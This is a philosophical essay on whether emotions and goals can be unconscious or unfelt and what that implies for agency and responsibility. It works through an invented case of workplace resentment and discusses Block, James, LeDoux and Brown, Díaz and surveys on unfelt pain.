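# Unconscious goals and emotions, and what they imply for agency and responsibility

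## What it means to call a goal or an emotion unconscious

An unconscious emotion is, roughly, an emotion that someone has without being aware of it. An unconscious goal is an aim that guides what someone does without their consciously representing it as an aim. Both ideas are familiar from everyday life, where people often believe that a friend is jealous or frightened even though the friend denies it. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether such states exist. They also disagree about agency, meaning whether what a person does from such a state is really their own doing, and about whether anyone deserves blame or praise for it.

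In an invented case, Ruth's firm promotes her colleague Colin to a post that she had wanted too. If anyone asks whether she resents him, she sincerely says no. Over the next month, she forgets to pass on three of the four messages that people leave with her for Colin. When the team reviews drafts, she criticises his more harshly than anyone else's. Her friends conclude that she resents him and does not know it.

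The friends could simply be wrong. If Ruth forgets one message in four, whoever it is for, she would still forget three or more of Colin's four by chance about one time in twenty. His drafts may also be worse than other people's. The friends need to know how often she forgets messages for others, and what she would say about the same draft with a different name on it. If she does treat Colin worse than other people, they have both a sincere denial and conduct that suggests otherwise. Díaz, in *Against emotions as feelings*, requires both of any evidence for an unconscious emotion. But several quite different explanations of what is going on in Ruth would fit that evidence.

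### Four things the word may mean

Hatzimoysis (2007), in *The case against unconscious emotions*, complained that writers use "unconscious emotion" in several senses and so risk misunderstanding one another. At least four senses are worth distinguishing.

**The cause is unnoticed.** Ruth may know that she has felt sour for weeks without realising that the promotion set it off. She denies resenting Colin because she has never connected the mood with him. In *Unconscious Emotion*, Winkielman and Berridge describe an experiment in which people were shown random visual patterns too briefly to see them consciously. Those shown the same patterns repeatedly later reported a better mood than those shown patterns without repeats. They were aware of their mood, since they reported it, but not of its cause. Hatzimoysis similarly says that someone may be fully aware of being afraid but unable to tell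 why.

**The state is noticed but misnamed.** Perhaps Ruth feels something whenever Colin speaks in a meeting, and takes it for boredom or concern about standards. Díaz's example is a person who is uneasy about a deadline and blames the coffee. Whiting, in *Consciousness and Emotion*, discusses a widower who first thought he was angry at the unfairness of life and later realised that he was angry with his wife for dying. Whiting allows that the widower may only have mistaken the cause of his anger, so the distinction between misnaming a state and missing its cause is not always clear. Some people are generally poor at identifying what they feel, a trait that psychologists call alexithymia. Others have a motive for misidentifying a feeling. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* describes how a person whose emotion seems out of place will make up a reason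 for it, typically a respectable one. If Ruth is doing this, we would expect her to say "I just care about the quality of the work", but she would also say that if it were true.

**The state is felt but unnoticed.** Ruth may feel a pang each time Colin's name comes up but not notice it because her mind is on the phone call or the spreadsheet. Whiting points out that young children surely feel their emotions but are unlikely to reflect on them. If this is Ruth's situation, a well-timed question might get a different answer from her.

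**The state is unfelt.** On the last story, Ruth has no pang to notice. She can stop and attend to how she feels about Colin, find nothing, and go on losing his messages. Díaz imagines a similar case. During a philosophical discussion, one friend makes a hurtful remark and then apologises, and the other calms down and enjoys the rest of the conversation. Later, the first friend observes that the other has been attacking every claim with unusual force, and asks whether the remark still hurts. The other looks inward and finds no bad feeling, but after going back over the conversation has to admit to having probably been a bit angry.

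Winkielman and Berridge reserve the strong sense of "unconscious" for cases like this, where a reaction is powerful enough to alter behaviour and people are unaware of it even while attending to their feelings. But people's failure to notice any anger is weaker evidence than it seems that the anger had no feel, because they could also have missed a feeling that was faint or had already passed.

Ruth's denial, as described, is compatible with all four stories. Choosing between them requires asking different questions about each: whether her mood has been low lately, what she would call the thing that happens in meetings, and whether she felt anything when she put the message slip aside.

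### Phenomenal, access and reflective consciousness

Part of the trouble is the word "conscious". The philosopher Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel concept", a word covering several different things. Three of them matter here.

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. It is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. For example, a woman's knowledge that her train leaves at six is access conscious if she can use it to work out when to pack, tell a friend the departure time and set off in time. A state is reflectively conscious if the person notices being in it, which makes it the object of another state, as when someone realises halfway through a quarrel, "I'm angry."

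Block gives an example that separates phenomenal, access and reflective consciousness. You are deep in conversation when, at noon, you suddenly realise that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside the window for some time. On Block's account, you were already experiencing the noise before noon, which is phenomenal consciousness, but it became available to your reasoning only at noon, which is access consciousness. You might also think at noon that you have been *experiencing* the noise all this while, and that would be reflective consciousness. Block admits that the example relies on introspection.

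A mental state can influence what someone does without being access-conscious. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the brain's primary visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. When an experimenter makes them guess, some can reliably tell a horizontal line from a vertical one there. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot use it as a premise or plan around it, so Block does not count it as access-conscious. An unconscious resentment would be similar. It could make Ruth drop messages, but she could not reason from it, for example by thinking, "I resent him, so somebody else had better review his draft."

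Block originally described access-conscious content as "poised" for use. *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, a later version of the paper, changed this to content that the mind broadcasts for use. Critics had objected to comparing being poised, which is a matter of what could happen, with a feeling, which is happening now. A resentment that Ruth could bring to mind with a little prompting might count as access-conscious under the old wording, but under the new one her mind would have to be broadcasting it already.

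A person can also know about an emotion that is not reflectively conscious. Suppose the friends show Ruth the tally of lost messages and she says, "I suppose I must resent him." She now believes that she resents Colin, and she can act on that belief by handing his drafts to someone else. But she inferred it from her conduct, as her friends did. Block, following the philosopher David Rosenthal, holds that the thought that makes a state reflectively conscious cannot rest on such an inference. If it could, a person would become conscious of anger merely by being talked into believing they were angry.

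Set against the four stories, the three kinds of consciousness give the following pattern.

| Ruth's resentment | Does she feel it? | Can she reason from it? | Does she notice it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| has an unnoticed cause | Yes | Yes, as a bad mood | Yes, without knowing what began it |
| is misnamed | Yes | Only under the wrong name | Yes, as something else |
| is felt but unnoticed | Yes | Not until something draws her attention to it | No |
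| is unfelt | No | Only if she infers it from her conduct | No |

Not everyone would accept the row for a resentment that is felt but unnoticed. The psychologists Lambie and Marcel, in *Consciousness and the varieties of emotion experience*, base their account on the idea that a person can have an experience without second-order awareness of it. But as Díaz notes, some theories of consciousness hold that a state is felt only when another state is about it, and others equate being felt with being accessible. On either view, if Ruth didn't register a pang in any way, she didn't have one. So what we say about her depends partly on a general theory of consciousness.

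### Occurrent states, standing states and dispositions

"Ruth resents Colin" can describe what Ruth feels at this moment or an attitude she has held for a year. An occurrent state is active now, like the flash of anger when a driver cuts in. A standing state persists while it is inactive, like a grudge a man holds even while he is asleep. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a tendency to snap at anyone who mentions the promotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) observes that everyday talk groups occurrences, such as panic, together with dispositions, such as hostility.

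In *Occurrent states*, Bartlett (2018) argues that "occurrent" does not simply mean "conscious", nor "standing" simply "dispositional", and proposes that occurrent states are the active ones. Equating "occurrent" with "conscious" would be especially damaging here, because it would make an active but unconscious emotion impossible by definition. Equating "standing" with "dispositional" is also doubtful, because a burst of fear is clearly occurrent, yet it disposes the frightened person to gloomy thoughts and an urge to run. Rowland Stout, in *Dormant and Active Emotional States* (2022), goes further and treats the burst as a disposition in the process of showing itself.

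In Whiting's example, Robert is angry all day about a pay rise he did not get, but for much of the day he is busy and does not feel angry. Few people would find this mysterious, and it is not evidence that an active emotion can lack a feeling. Philosophers disagree over whether Robert's day-long anger is itself an emotion or only a disposition to have angry episodes. Similarly, when Ruth says that she does not resent Colin, she may be right about how she feels at that moment but wrong about the last three months.

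These distinctions settle much of the dispute. Someone who holds that every emotion involves feeling can still grant that Ruth has been ready to bristle at Colin since the spring, and that she has misnamed what she feels, overlooked it, or missed where it came from. The remaining question is whether Ruth's resentment could be active on a particular Tuesday afternoon, pushing Colin's message out of her mind, while she feels none of it. Whiting bets that this never happens, and Díaz argues that it does. Evidence that bears on this question is scarcer than the size of the literature suggests. Even Díaz, who believes in unfelt emotions, sets aside many studies of hidden emotional images because the experimenters never asked the participants how they felt.

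### Emotions, motives and goals

There is no agreed definition of emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She judges the bear dangerous, her heart races, she has an unpleasant feeling, her face changes, her attention fixes on the bear, and she is inclined to flee. Theorists disagree about which of these components an emotion must have. In this section, an emotion is a response to something as mattering to oneself, which usually includes several of these components. This definition leaves open whether an emotion must include feeling.

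A motive is a state that moves someone to act. A goal is an outcome that someone adjusts her behaviour to bring about. In Ruth's case the emotion would be resentment, and it would also be a motive if it moved her to withhold the messages. Her goal would be something like for Colin to do badly in the new job.

Ruth could have the emotion without the goal. Resentment might just make anything connected with Colin unpleasant to think about, so that she forgets his messages, but not for any purpose. One way to tell would be to see what she does when her forgetting no longer affects him. Suppose the office starts forwarding messages automatically, and Ruth then begins to leave Colin off meeting invitations. A single change like this would prove little, but if such changes keep happening and keep hurting him, they would support the idea that she has a goal.

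Feeling also matters less to whether a goal is unconscious than to whether an emotion is. Block counts desires among the states that have a felt side, but an aim can guide behaviour for hours without any distinctive feeling, as the aim of getting home guides a driver who is thinking about dinner. So whether a goal is felt matters much less than whether the agent can notice it and reason from it.

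### Responsibility in two senses

Suppose the friends are right that resentment explains the lost messages. They may hold Ruth responsible in the sense of attributability, meaning that the forgetting reflects on who she is. It shows her to be envious, or small-minded about other people's success, in a way that forgetting through exhaustion would not. They may also hold her responsible in the sense of accountability, meaning that Colin can fairly reproach her, that her manager can fairly penalise her, or that she owes Colin an apology and some help repairing the damage.

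The two often go together, but they don't have to. Someone might think the forgetting reveals an ugly streak in Ruth but that punishing her for it would be unfair, since she had no inkling of it and no obvious way of finding out. Ruth may also owe Colin an apology for three lost messages even if she lost them through plain carelessness, not resentment. The same issue arises with praise. If the messages had been complaints about Colin, and Ruth had forgotten them out of an affection she would never admit to, people would have to ask whether she deserved credit for the kindness.

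Ruth's case raises three questions that apply to anyone in her position. Is the unconscious state real, or a story observers tell to make sense of her conduct? If it is real, is the resulting act her own, or something that merely happens in her, like a sneeze? And is she answerable for it, in either sense? Answering one question does not answer the others. The resentment could be real even if the forgetting was not her act, and the forgetting could be her act even if it would be unfair to blame her for it.

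## The view that every emotion is felt

Many philosophers and psychologists would say that Ruth cannot be resenting Colin while she feels no resentment. On their view, which can be called the experiential account, feeling is an essential part of emotion. Whiting counts even Sigmund Freud as a supporter, since Freud wrote that it is "surely of the essence of an emotion that we should feel it".

Defenders of the account know that people often deny emotions that everyone around them can see. They think such people feel the emotion without noticing it, call it by the wrong name, or feel it too faintly to report it. To assess the account, we need to check whether there is good reason to think feeling is essential to emotion, and whether these explanations fit the cases.

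### James's subtraction argument

The psychologist William James proposed in *What is an Emotion?* (1884) that seeing a bear directly causes changes in the body, and that fear is our feeling of those changes as they happen. Most people suppose instead that we meet the bear, become frightened and therefore run. James limited his claim to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, such as fear, rage and grief, and set aside quieter pleasures like that of solving a problem.

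His main argument is a thought experiment, now known as the subtraction argument. Applied to rage, it runs as follows.

1. Imagine being in a rage.
2. Take away, in imagination, every feeling of the body's part in it, such as the heat in the chest, the flushed face, the clenched teeth and the urge to act violently.
3. Look at what remains. James found only a cool judgement that somebody deserves punishment.
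4. A cool judgement of that kind is not rage.
5. So the rage consisted of the bodily feelings.

James admitted that some people who tried this thought experiment reported a different result, and that many could not understand the question. Asked to imagine finding something funny with no tendency to laugh, they answered that they would always laugh. He claimed only that emotion without bodily feeling is inconceivable for human beings, not that it is a contradiction. Not everyone agrees even with that. When Díaz put the thought experiment to volunteers, most thought that their emotion would remain.

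A more serious problem is that James removes the bodily changes along with the feeling of them. He asks the reader to picture rage with limp muscles, calm breathing and a placid face. But someone with unfelt anger would still have the tight jaw and the urge to attack, and would lack only the feeling of them. James never asks the reader to imagine that person because he believed no such person could exist. He held that every bodily change is felt "acutely or obscurely" the moment it occurs. His evidence was that people who attend to their bodies are surprised by how many small sensations they find, such as a slight tightening of the brows when something worries them. After a few such examples, he took the point as admitted. But finding a sensation when you look for it does not show that you felt it before you looked.

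James also describes an episode from his childhood that fits awkwardly with later uses of his theory. At seven or eight he stirred a bucket of horse's blood with a stick, feeling nothing but curiosity, and then fainted. James treats the faint as a direct bodily effect of seeing blood, with no horror involved. A believer in unfelt emotion might say instead that the boy was horrified without feeling it. This choice between an unfelt emotion and a merely bodily reaction recurs in almost every case below.

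Whiting offers a different argument from introspection. When you are afraid, you can attend to the fear and then to how it feels. If your attention does not move, Whiting suggests, that is because the fear and its feel are the same thing. A bruise is different, because it is more than the way it hurts. But any fear you can attend to in this way is conscious, so the exercise would never reveal an unfelt fear, even if some exist. It could show at most that *felt* fear is nothing over and above its feel, and an opponent could accept that while holding that other fears have no feel.

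### Later versions

The psychologist Gerald Clore holds that emotions always have a felt side and are therefore always conscious in at least that sense, according to *The nature and meaning of emotional consciousness*, a 2018 conference abstract. He titled a 1994 essay *Why Emotions Are Never Unconscious*. About ten years later, he and three colleagues wrote *Seven Sins in the Study of Unconscious Affect*, a chapter in a Guilford Press volume that also included a chapter by Winkielman and Berridge, who take the opposite view.

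One objection to equating emotions with feelings is that emotions are also *about* things. Ruth's resentment would be about Colin's promotion, and it is hard to see how a hot sensation in the chest could be about a promotion. Kriegel reports in *Towards a New Feeling Theory of Emotion* that many philosophers consider the old feeling theory hopelessly naive, partly for this reason and partly because it does not allow for unconscious emotions. Kriegel thinks a revised theory can answer both objections and keep the essential link between emotion and feeling.

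Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni answer the complaint by describing an emotion as a "felt bodily attitude" towards something. As Díaz explains their view, a person who has a given kind of emotion treats its object as having a certain value. To admire someone is to regard them as admirable, and to be angry about a remark is to regard it as offensive. They add that the person feels this attitude in the body. Whiting would rather give up the idea that emotions are about anything. Guilt, for example, might be an anxious sensation that counts as guilt only because thoughts of having done wrong trigger it. On that view, an unpleasant feeling in Ruth would presumably count as resentment because thoughts of Colin's promotion had triggered it.

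The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown draw more on brain research. In *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* (2017), they define fear as "the conscious feeling one has when in danger". In their example, someone sees a snake underfoot, and two processes start in parallel. Circuits centred on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, produce freezing, a faster heartbeat and other defensive responses. LeDoux and Brown call these *defensive survival circuits* and do not count their activity as fear. Meanwhile, the cortex combines the sight of the snake with memories of what snakes can do, forming a representation that is not yet conscious. The person becomes conscious of the danger only when the brain represents this representation in turn, which is why the theory is called "higher-order". The person feels fear only if they are also aware that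 they themselves might get bitten.

LeDoux and Brown cite several findings in support:

- People's reports of fear match their behaviour and bodily reactions poorly.
- Threatening images shown too briefly to see can activate the amygdala and the body while people report no fear, even when experimenters tell them to introspect.
- Damage to the amygdala disrupts bodily responses to threats, but it does not stop people from experiencing fear.

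This is good evidence that the defensive response and the feeling can occur separately. It does not show which of them should be called "fear", because someone who believes in unfelt fear would expect the same findings. LeDoux and Brown settle that question by definition. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, gives a practical reason for the choice. When scientists called the amygdala's circuits "fear circuits", the public took this to mean that the feeling of fear had been located there. Sander and Delplanque (2021), in *Unconscious emotional processing*, similarly advise researchers to study unconscious emotional *processes* rather than "unconscious emotions".

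LeDoux and Brown accept that an animal might be conscious of danger, but under their definition its state would not be an emotion if the animal lacked the necessary self-awareness. A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* objects that this goes too far, given decades of work by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp on emotional circuits that all mammals share. The view that every emotion is felt does not require denying that a terrified dog has an emotion.

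### Felt but not noticed

The philosopher Peter Goldie imagines a driver who sees an out-of-control car approaching on the wrong side of the road. The driver swerves, and only afterwards notices the cold sweat, the pounding heart and the tight grip on the wheel. Goldie expects us to agree that the driver was afraid during the swerve, though not consciously. Deonna and Teroni discuss a slower case, in which someone behaves atrociously for several minutes and becomes conscious of being angry only when someone else points it out.

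The experiential side usually replies by distinguishing phenomenal from reflective consciousness, and says that the driver felt the fear but had no attention to spare for noticing it. This account is reasonable, but there are at least two others. LeDoux and Brown could say that the driver's survival circuits prepared the body for danger and that fear began only when the driver took in what had nearly happened. Or the driver may have been afraid during the swerve and felt nothing. Sweat and a racing heart do not settle which account is right, because, as Hatzimoysis points out, a bodily change is not by itself a fear response. The hair on your skin may rise because of a draught or a rough jumper. To find out, someone would have to ask the driver during the swerve to attend to how it felt, which would be dangerous.

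Díaz is willing to let the experiential side have the driver. His objection concerns people who do attend to their feelings:

1. If someone has a feeling and cannot notice it, something must be getting in the way.
2. In the familiar examples, the obstacle is distraction. The driver is busy with the road, and in Block's example the conversation keeps the listener from noticing the drill.
3. Some people turn their attention to their feelings, with nothing else to do, and still find no sign of an emotion that their behaviour suggests they have.
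4. Distraction therefore cannot explain these cases, and there is no reason to think that the emotion was felt.

One of his examples is the friend who argues fiercely after the apology but notices no bad feeling. The other is the masked-face drinking study, in which hidden pictures of faces changed how much people drank but not how they said they felt.

The example of the friend is weaker than it looks. The friend looks inward only after the argument has stopped, so a flash of irritation at each new claim, gone by the pause, would explain both the behaviour and the report. The friend also has an obvious motive not to find any anger, because finding it would mean admitting to still holding the remark against someone whose apology the friend had accepted. Díaz allows that people's reports of their feelings are reliable only when they have no motive to misreport them.

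Participants in the drinking study had no such motive, so defenders of this view must explain its results differently. Whiting suggests that the feeling may have been too faint to report, or that the hidden faces may have changed people's behaviour without causing any emotion.

Attention does sometimes change what people report feeling. Repressors are people who report low anxiety but score high on defensiveness, and their bodies often react as anxious people's do. Díaz cites an experiment by Derakshan and Eysenck in which repressors told to focus on their feelings reported as much anxiety as other people. They seem to have been overlooking a feeling, as one would expect on the experiential account. But focusing on their feelings might also have made them anxious, and Díaz adds that repressors did better than others on a task that anxiety might be expected to disrupt.

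### Felt but misnamed, or too faint to report

Hatzimoysis argues convincingly that people with alexithymia are not evidence for unfelt emotions. They feel something and cannot say what it is.

However, misnaming can explain only cases in which the person reports some feeling. Díaz's friend reported enjoying the conversation. In the drinking study, the experimenters asked people how pleasant and intense their feelings were, so nobody had to choose between "angry" and "bored". Someone who mistook mild anger for boredom should still have reported feeling a bit worse.

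LeDoux and Brown cannot appeal to misnaming, because they hold that people can never be mistaken about which emotion they are feeling. On their view, the emotion is the experience. If Ruth experiences boredom in meetings, she is bored, whatever her friends say. Hatzimoysis and Whiting allow that she could be feeling resentment and calling it boredom. So two people who agree that every emotion is felt may disagree about whether Ruth is resentful.

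Hatzimoysis also presents believers in unconscious fear with a dilemma. In some experiments, people see a picture of a snake or a spider for a few milliseconds before another image masks it, and their skin then conducts electricity slightly better, as it does in fear. If no experience of fear can occur in so short a time, there was no fear for them to be unaware of. If the fear is supposed to show in the skin, believers have to explain why a change in the skin amounts to fear. The first half is not convincing, because a reaction to the picture could last much longer than the picture itself. The second half is a fair demand, and a skin reading alone cannot meet it. It would help to know whether the same people also kept away from spiders afterwards, or became quicker to see danger elsewhere.

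Whiting thinks that some feelings may be too slight or too brief for people to notice, but could still have large effects on behaviour. Díaz replies that the hidden faces had a strong effect on drinking, which suggests that any emotion behind it was not especially weak. Whiting's argument seems stronger, because even a faint feeling might strongly bias a choice if nothing else is pushing against it.

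But if the feelings are merely faint, better measurement should detect them. Díaz proposes repeating the experiment with a scale on which people can report smaller differences. If a difference appeared, it would support Whiting. If none appeared, Whiting could still say that the feelings were too faint to detect, but there would be less reason to believe this the finer the scale and the more participants there were.

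### Theories that leave no room for unnoticed feelings

The claim that Goldie's driver felt fear without noticing it requires a theory of consciousness that allows unnoticed feelings, such as Block's. Higher-order theories, such as David Rosenthal's, do not allow them. Neither does global workspace theory, which equates being felt with being accessible, nor do attention-based theories, such as the philosopher Jesse Prinz's, which make attention necessary for consciousness.

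If one of these theories is right, and the driver's fear was wholly unnoticed, then the driver did not feel it. A defender of the experiential account would have to say that the driver was not yet afraid, and LeDoux and Brown take this kind of view. Prinz thinks instead that emotions can be unfelt, because he takes them to be perceptions of changes in the body, and perceptions can be unconscious. So a theory that ties feeling to noticing does not settle whether unfelt emotions exist, but if it is right, we have to say either that the driver had fear without feeling it or that the driver was not afraid.

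LeDoux and Brown distinguish passively noticing an experience from deliberately scrutinising it, and they think passive noticing is enough for feeling. The driver may have been passively aware of being afraid, and so felt the fear, without stopping to examine it. But this distinction gives little reason to think that people who have looked for a feeling and found none had one anyway.

LeDoux and Brown also object that Block's view allows experiences that the person does not know about and that scientists would struggle to confirm or refute. This is a problem for anyone who uses his view to defend the experiential account. If Ruth could be feeling resentment that she has no way of detecting, nothing she says about her feelings could count as evidence that she isn't. Díaz avoids this problem by assuming that people who look for their feelings can usually find them, unless they have a reason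 not to. Without some such assumption, his evidence would not show that an emotion was unfelt.

### Arnaud's two meanings

The philosopher Sarah Arnaud has tried to show that the two sides do not really disagree. Arnaud's *Unconscious Emotions* distinguishes two meanings of "emotional consciousness", and the conference abstract *The nature and meaning of emotional consciousness* sets out the same idea in more detail. The first is consciousness *through* an emotion. When you are afraid, the unpleasant, agitated feeling is itself a way of being conscious of the world as frightening. The second is consciousness *of* an emotion, where you are aware of the fear itself, by sensing the unpleasantness and agitation or by applying the concept of fear to yourself. On this account, every emotion is conscious in the first sense but some are unconscious in the second, so Clore and those who believe in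 unconscious emotions would both be right, each about a different meaning.

This settles some of the argument. If "unconscious anger" only means anger that the angry person hasn't noticed, Clore and Whiting have no reason to object. But Winkielman and Berridge describe emotional reactions that occur "despite the absence of subjective feelings", and Díaz argues that feeling is not essential to emotion. They deny what is supposed to be common ground, that there is always something it is like to have an emotion.

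Still, the distinction suggests a better reply to Díaz than the one about distraction. People who look inward for a feeling may miss it because it lies in how someone else seems to them. If you are irritated with someone, you may notice how silly their arguments sound before you notice any irritation in yourself. Díaz's friend could have felt anger all along in the way the other person's claims seemed wrong and in need of correction. This reply would not help much with the drinking study, where people were asked about their own feelings and showed no difference, but it may often fit everyday cases of denied anger.

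### What this implies about Ruth

Suppose Ruth puts a message for Colin under a pile of papers and forgets it. If the experiential account is right, either she felt some resentment at that moment, even if it was slight or she mistook it for something else, or resentment was not at work in her then and something else made her forget.

The idea of consciousness through an emotion makes the felt version easier to believe. Ruth may find nothing when she asks herself how she feels about Colin, but his name on a message slip may strike her as tiresome, and his sentences may annoy her. Changing the name on a draft would help to test this. If the prose annoys her only when she thinks Colin wrote it, that would be good evidence of a feeling directed at him. If she marks his drafts down but feels no annoyance, the experiential account is harder to defend.

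Its defenders would then have to say what else is making her treat Colin differently. They could say that she is disposed to feel resentful, as she might be even when asleep, and that this explains the pattern over three months. But this disposition does not explain why she lost this message on an afternoon when she felt no resentment. LeDoux and Brown would say that she is correct when she denies resenting Colin. Her friends would be wrong about what she experienced, even if they might be right that resentment would make sense of her behaviour.

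LeDoux and Brown would still need to explain the lost messages. A defensive reflex, like freezing at the sight of a snake, is a poor explanation because Ruth's behaviour depends on knowing who got the promotion and whose message she is holding. But their theory allows for unconscious representations that draw on memory and include the self, and one of these might represent Colin's promotion as an injury to her. It could make her forget his messages and be harsh about his drafts. LeDoux and Brown would not call it resentment, because she does not feel it, but it would have many of the effects her friends had in mind when they used the word.

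## The view that an emotion can exist without being felt

A man who goes to bed angry with his brother is usually still angry with him in the morning, and some people stay angry for decades. Díaz imagines someone who has admired the basketball player Pau Gasol since 2001. This fan has been asleep for about a third of that time and thinking about other things for most of the rest. Distraction, the usual explanation of an unnoticed feeling, can't explain this case, because it would mean that the fan feels admiration all night and doesn't notice it while asleep.

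So if the fan's admiration is an emotion, an emotion can go unfelt for most of the time it exists. The most popular response, which Díaz calls Mere Dispositions, is to deny that the admiration is an emotion. On this view, the fan has only a disposition to have emotions, such as a tendency to feel admiration when watching Gasol's old games, and only the episodes that result are emotions. The alternative is that the admiration is itself an emotion, which is inactive while the fan sleeps.

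### Are lasting emotions only dispositions?

The dispute is about whether emotions have to involve feeling, so defenders of Mere Dispositions can't just point out that the fan doesn't feel the admiration. They need another reason to deny that it is an emotion.

One possible reason is that standing states in general are dispositions and occurrent states are not. Bartlett rejects this because an occurrent fear also disposes people to think and act in certain ways, and because a standing state can be the manifestation of a disposition. In Díaz's example, someone grieving after a break-up comes to believe that nobody will ever love them again. The belief may last for years, but it also expresses the grief.

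When Bartlett calls occurrent states active, he means that their properties are changing, as an active volcano's are. This is not the same as being conscious. In an example Díaz takes from him, you believe you should bow if you meet the queen, but when you meet her, you forget. You had the belief all along, but it did not become active and so did not affect what you did. If only active states affect behaviour, and some unconscious states affect it, then some unconscious states are active. The comparison with volcanoes may be too narrow, though. A resentment might steadily keep Ruth's mind off Colin's messages without changing much, as a dam holds back water for years.

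Rowland Stout, in *Dormant and Active Emotional States*, distinguishes two levels of disposition. A touchy man is disposed to become angry, even when he is not angry with anyone. Stout would call his touchiness a second-order disposition, a kind of emotional sensitivity. Once the man is angry with his brother over a will, he has a first-order disposition, perhaps to brood and answer sharply, and for Stout this disposition *is* the anger. It is dormant while he sleeps, and it can be active even when he is struggling to suppress it.

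Naar would drop the contrast between dispositional and occurrent emotions and speak instead of long-term and short-term emotional states. But duration can't be the whole difference. As Díaz points out, someone could develop a fear of dogs and lose it in therapy the same day, while a bereaved person's active sadness may last through several sleepless nights.

Defenders of Mere Dispositions have a good reply. They don't need a general theory of standing states, because they can say that "admire" works like "smoke". We can say that a sleeping man smokes twenty cigarettes a day, but nobody concludes that he is smoking in some dormant way while he sleeps. We name the habit after the episodes. In the same way, we may say that the fan has admired Gasol since 2001 only because the fan has so often felt admiration for him. Those episodes also create dispositions, but the dispositions needn't be a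 kind of admiration, just as a smoker's disposition to cough isn't a kind of smoking.

This reply works well for the fan, but less well for the man with the brother if he leaves his brother's letters unopened even on days when he feels no anger. A mere tendency to feel anger from time to time would not explain the unopened letters. The defender could insist that the man felt something each time, or could allow that the disposition affects what he does without any feeling. But a disposition that does that is hard to distinguish from what Stout calls anger.

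Lasting emotions therefore don't settle whether an *active* emotion can be unfelt. Díaz lists Prinz, who believes that it can, among those who treat lasting emotions as mere dispositions. The question about the afternoon when Ruth loses Colin's message is still open.

### What people ordinarily think

Another argument for the view that emotions are feelings is that it is common sense. Sizer, in *What Feelings Can't Do*, quotes the philosopher Robert Kraut calling it that. Researchers can check whether most people hold this view.

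In *Emotions and the body*, Díaz tested James's subtraction argument on 189 people online. They thought of a dangerous, offensive or sad situation, imagined being in it, and then imagined having none of the bodily feelings that James lists. About three quarters said they would probably or definitely still be afraid, angry or sad. Their average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.1 on a four-point scale, so the bodily feelings made some difference. In a follow-up, 73 people recalled a real event until they felt the emotion again, and then imagined feeling no changes in their bodies. More than nine in ten still rated their emotion above zero on a scale from 0 to 6, although that is a lenient threshold.

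These results count against James, but they provide little evidence about unfelt emotion. People who took away the racing heart and the clenched teeth may have kept some other feeling, such as dread. Díaz himself suggests that emotional feelings may persist without bodily ones.

Díaz, in *What do people think is an emotion?*, used short stories in which someone steps outside and notices something in the street. The stories about fear varied in whether the person saw it as dangerous, felt their body trembling or felt an urge to escape. Stories about anger, disgust, sadness and joy were similar. Across four studies of 204 to 339 participants each, the person's view of the situation had the largest effect on whether participants thought the person had the emotion. In the biggest study, 63% thought so when the person only saw the situation in the relevant way, compared with 54% for the urge alone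 and 33% for the bodily change alone. But these stories don't rule out every feeling, because seeing something as dangerous may itself feel like something.

In *Unfelt pain* (2018), Reuter and Sytsma asked about unfelt states more directly, in 17 studies with over 1,600 native English speakers. In one story, Sally burns her hand at work and takes a painkiller. When the doctor presses on the hand, she shrugs and says she feels no pain. Of 156 people who read this version, 70.5% said there was still a pain in her hand. In another story, a soldier with a bullet wound tells a medic he feels no pain, and dies soon after without ever having felt any. Of 97 people, 67% said he had a pain but didn't feel it.

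People's answers also depended on the wording of the question. When 204 people chose between statements about how many pains are felt, 46% chose "all". When another 106 people considered how much of the time you feel a pain that you have, only 8.5% chose "all of the time". Asked whether it is possible to have a pain that is not felt, 61% of 64 people said yes.

People may not think of emotions the way they think of pain. Reuter and Sytsma suspect that most people regard pain as a condition of the injured part of the body. Sally's hand is still burned when the painkiller is working, so on that view the pain is still there even though she doesn't feel it. Nothing about Ruth corresponds to the burned hand. Díaz does say that most people accept unfelt emotions, citing *Emotion and error*, a study he did with Kurth and Kosacz, but he lists it as unpublished and gives no figures.

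So the surveys give some reason to doubt that common sense requires emotions to be felt, although the clearest results are about pain. Reuter and Díaz, in *Distinguishing the Phenomenal from the Cognitive*, likewise argue that ordinary people distinguish emotions from emotional feelings. But no survey could show that unfelt emotions exist. Díaz replies that a theory of emotion has to explain what people are talking about when they say they are angry or afraid, or it will be a theory of something else. That is a good reason to begin with ordinary opinion, but ordinary opinion may still be wrong.

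People's moral opinions may also affect their judgements about emotion. Prinzing, Earp and Knobe start from earlier findings that people consider morally good agents happier than bad ones. If something similar is true of resentment, people who disapprove of how Ruth treats Colin may be quicker to say that she resents him.

Asking people about particular moments in their own lives might work better. In *Toward a Phenomenology of Feelings*, Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge (2012) had people describe what they were experiencing just before a beeper went off at random. The researchers report moments of emotion without feeling, and speculate that experiencing feelings is a skill people develop over time. But counting such a moment as one of emotion requires a sign of emotion other than a feeling, and it is not obvious what that sign should be.

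### Perceiving the body without feeling it

People who feel angry can often tell from the feeling that they are angry and not afraid. If Ruth feels nothing, something else must determine that her state is resentment, rather than fear of Colin or just a belief that she deserved the job more than he did. People who believe in unfelt emotions disagree about what that is.

Prinz's answer depends on his view that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, and that these perceptions can be unconscious. On this view, if someone sees a snake and their brain unconsciously registers their racing heart, they are afraid without feeling afraid. To explain how this perception can be about the danger the snake poses, Prinz relies on the idea that a state represents what it has the function of detecting. The perception is about danger roughly as a smoke alarm's noise is about smoke.

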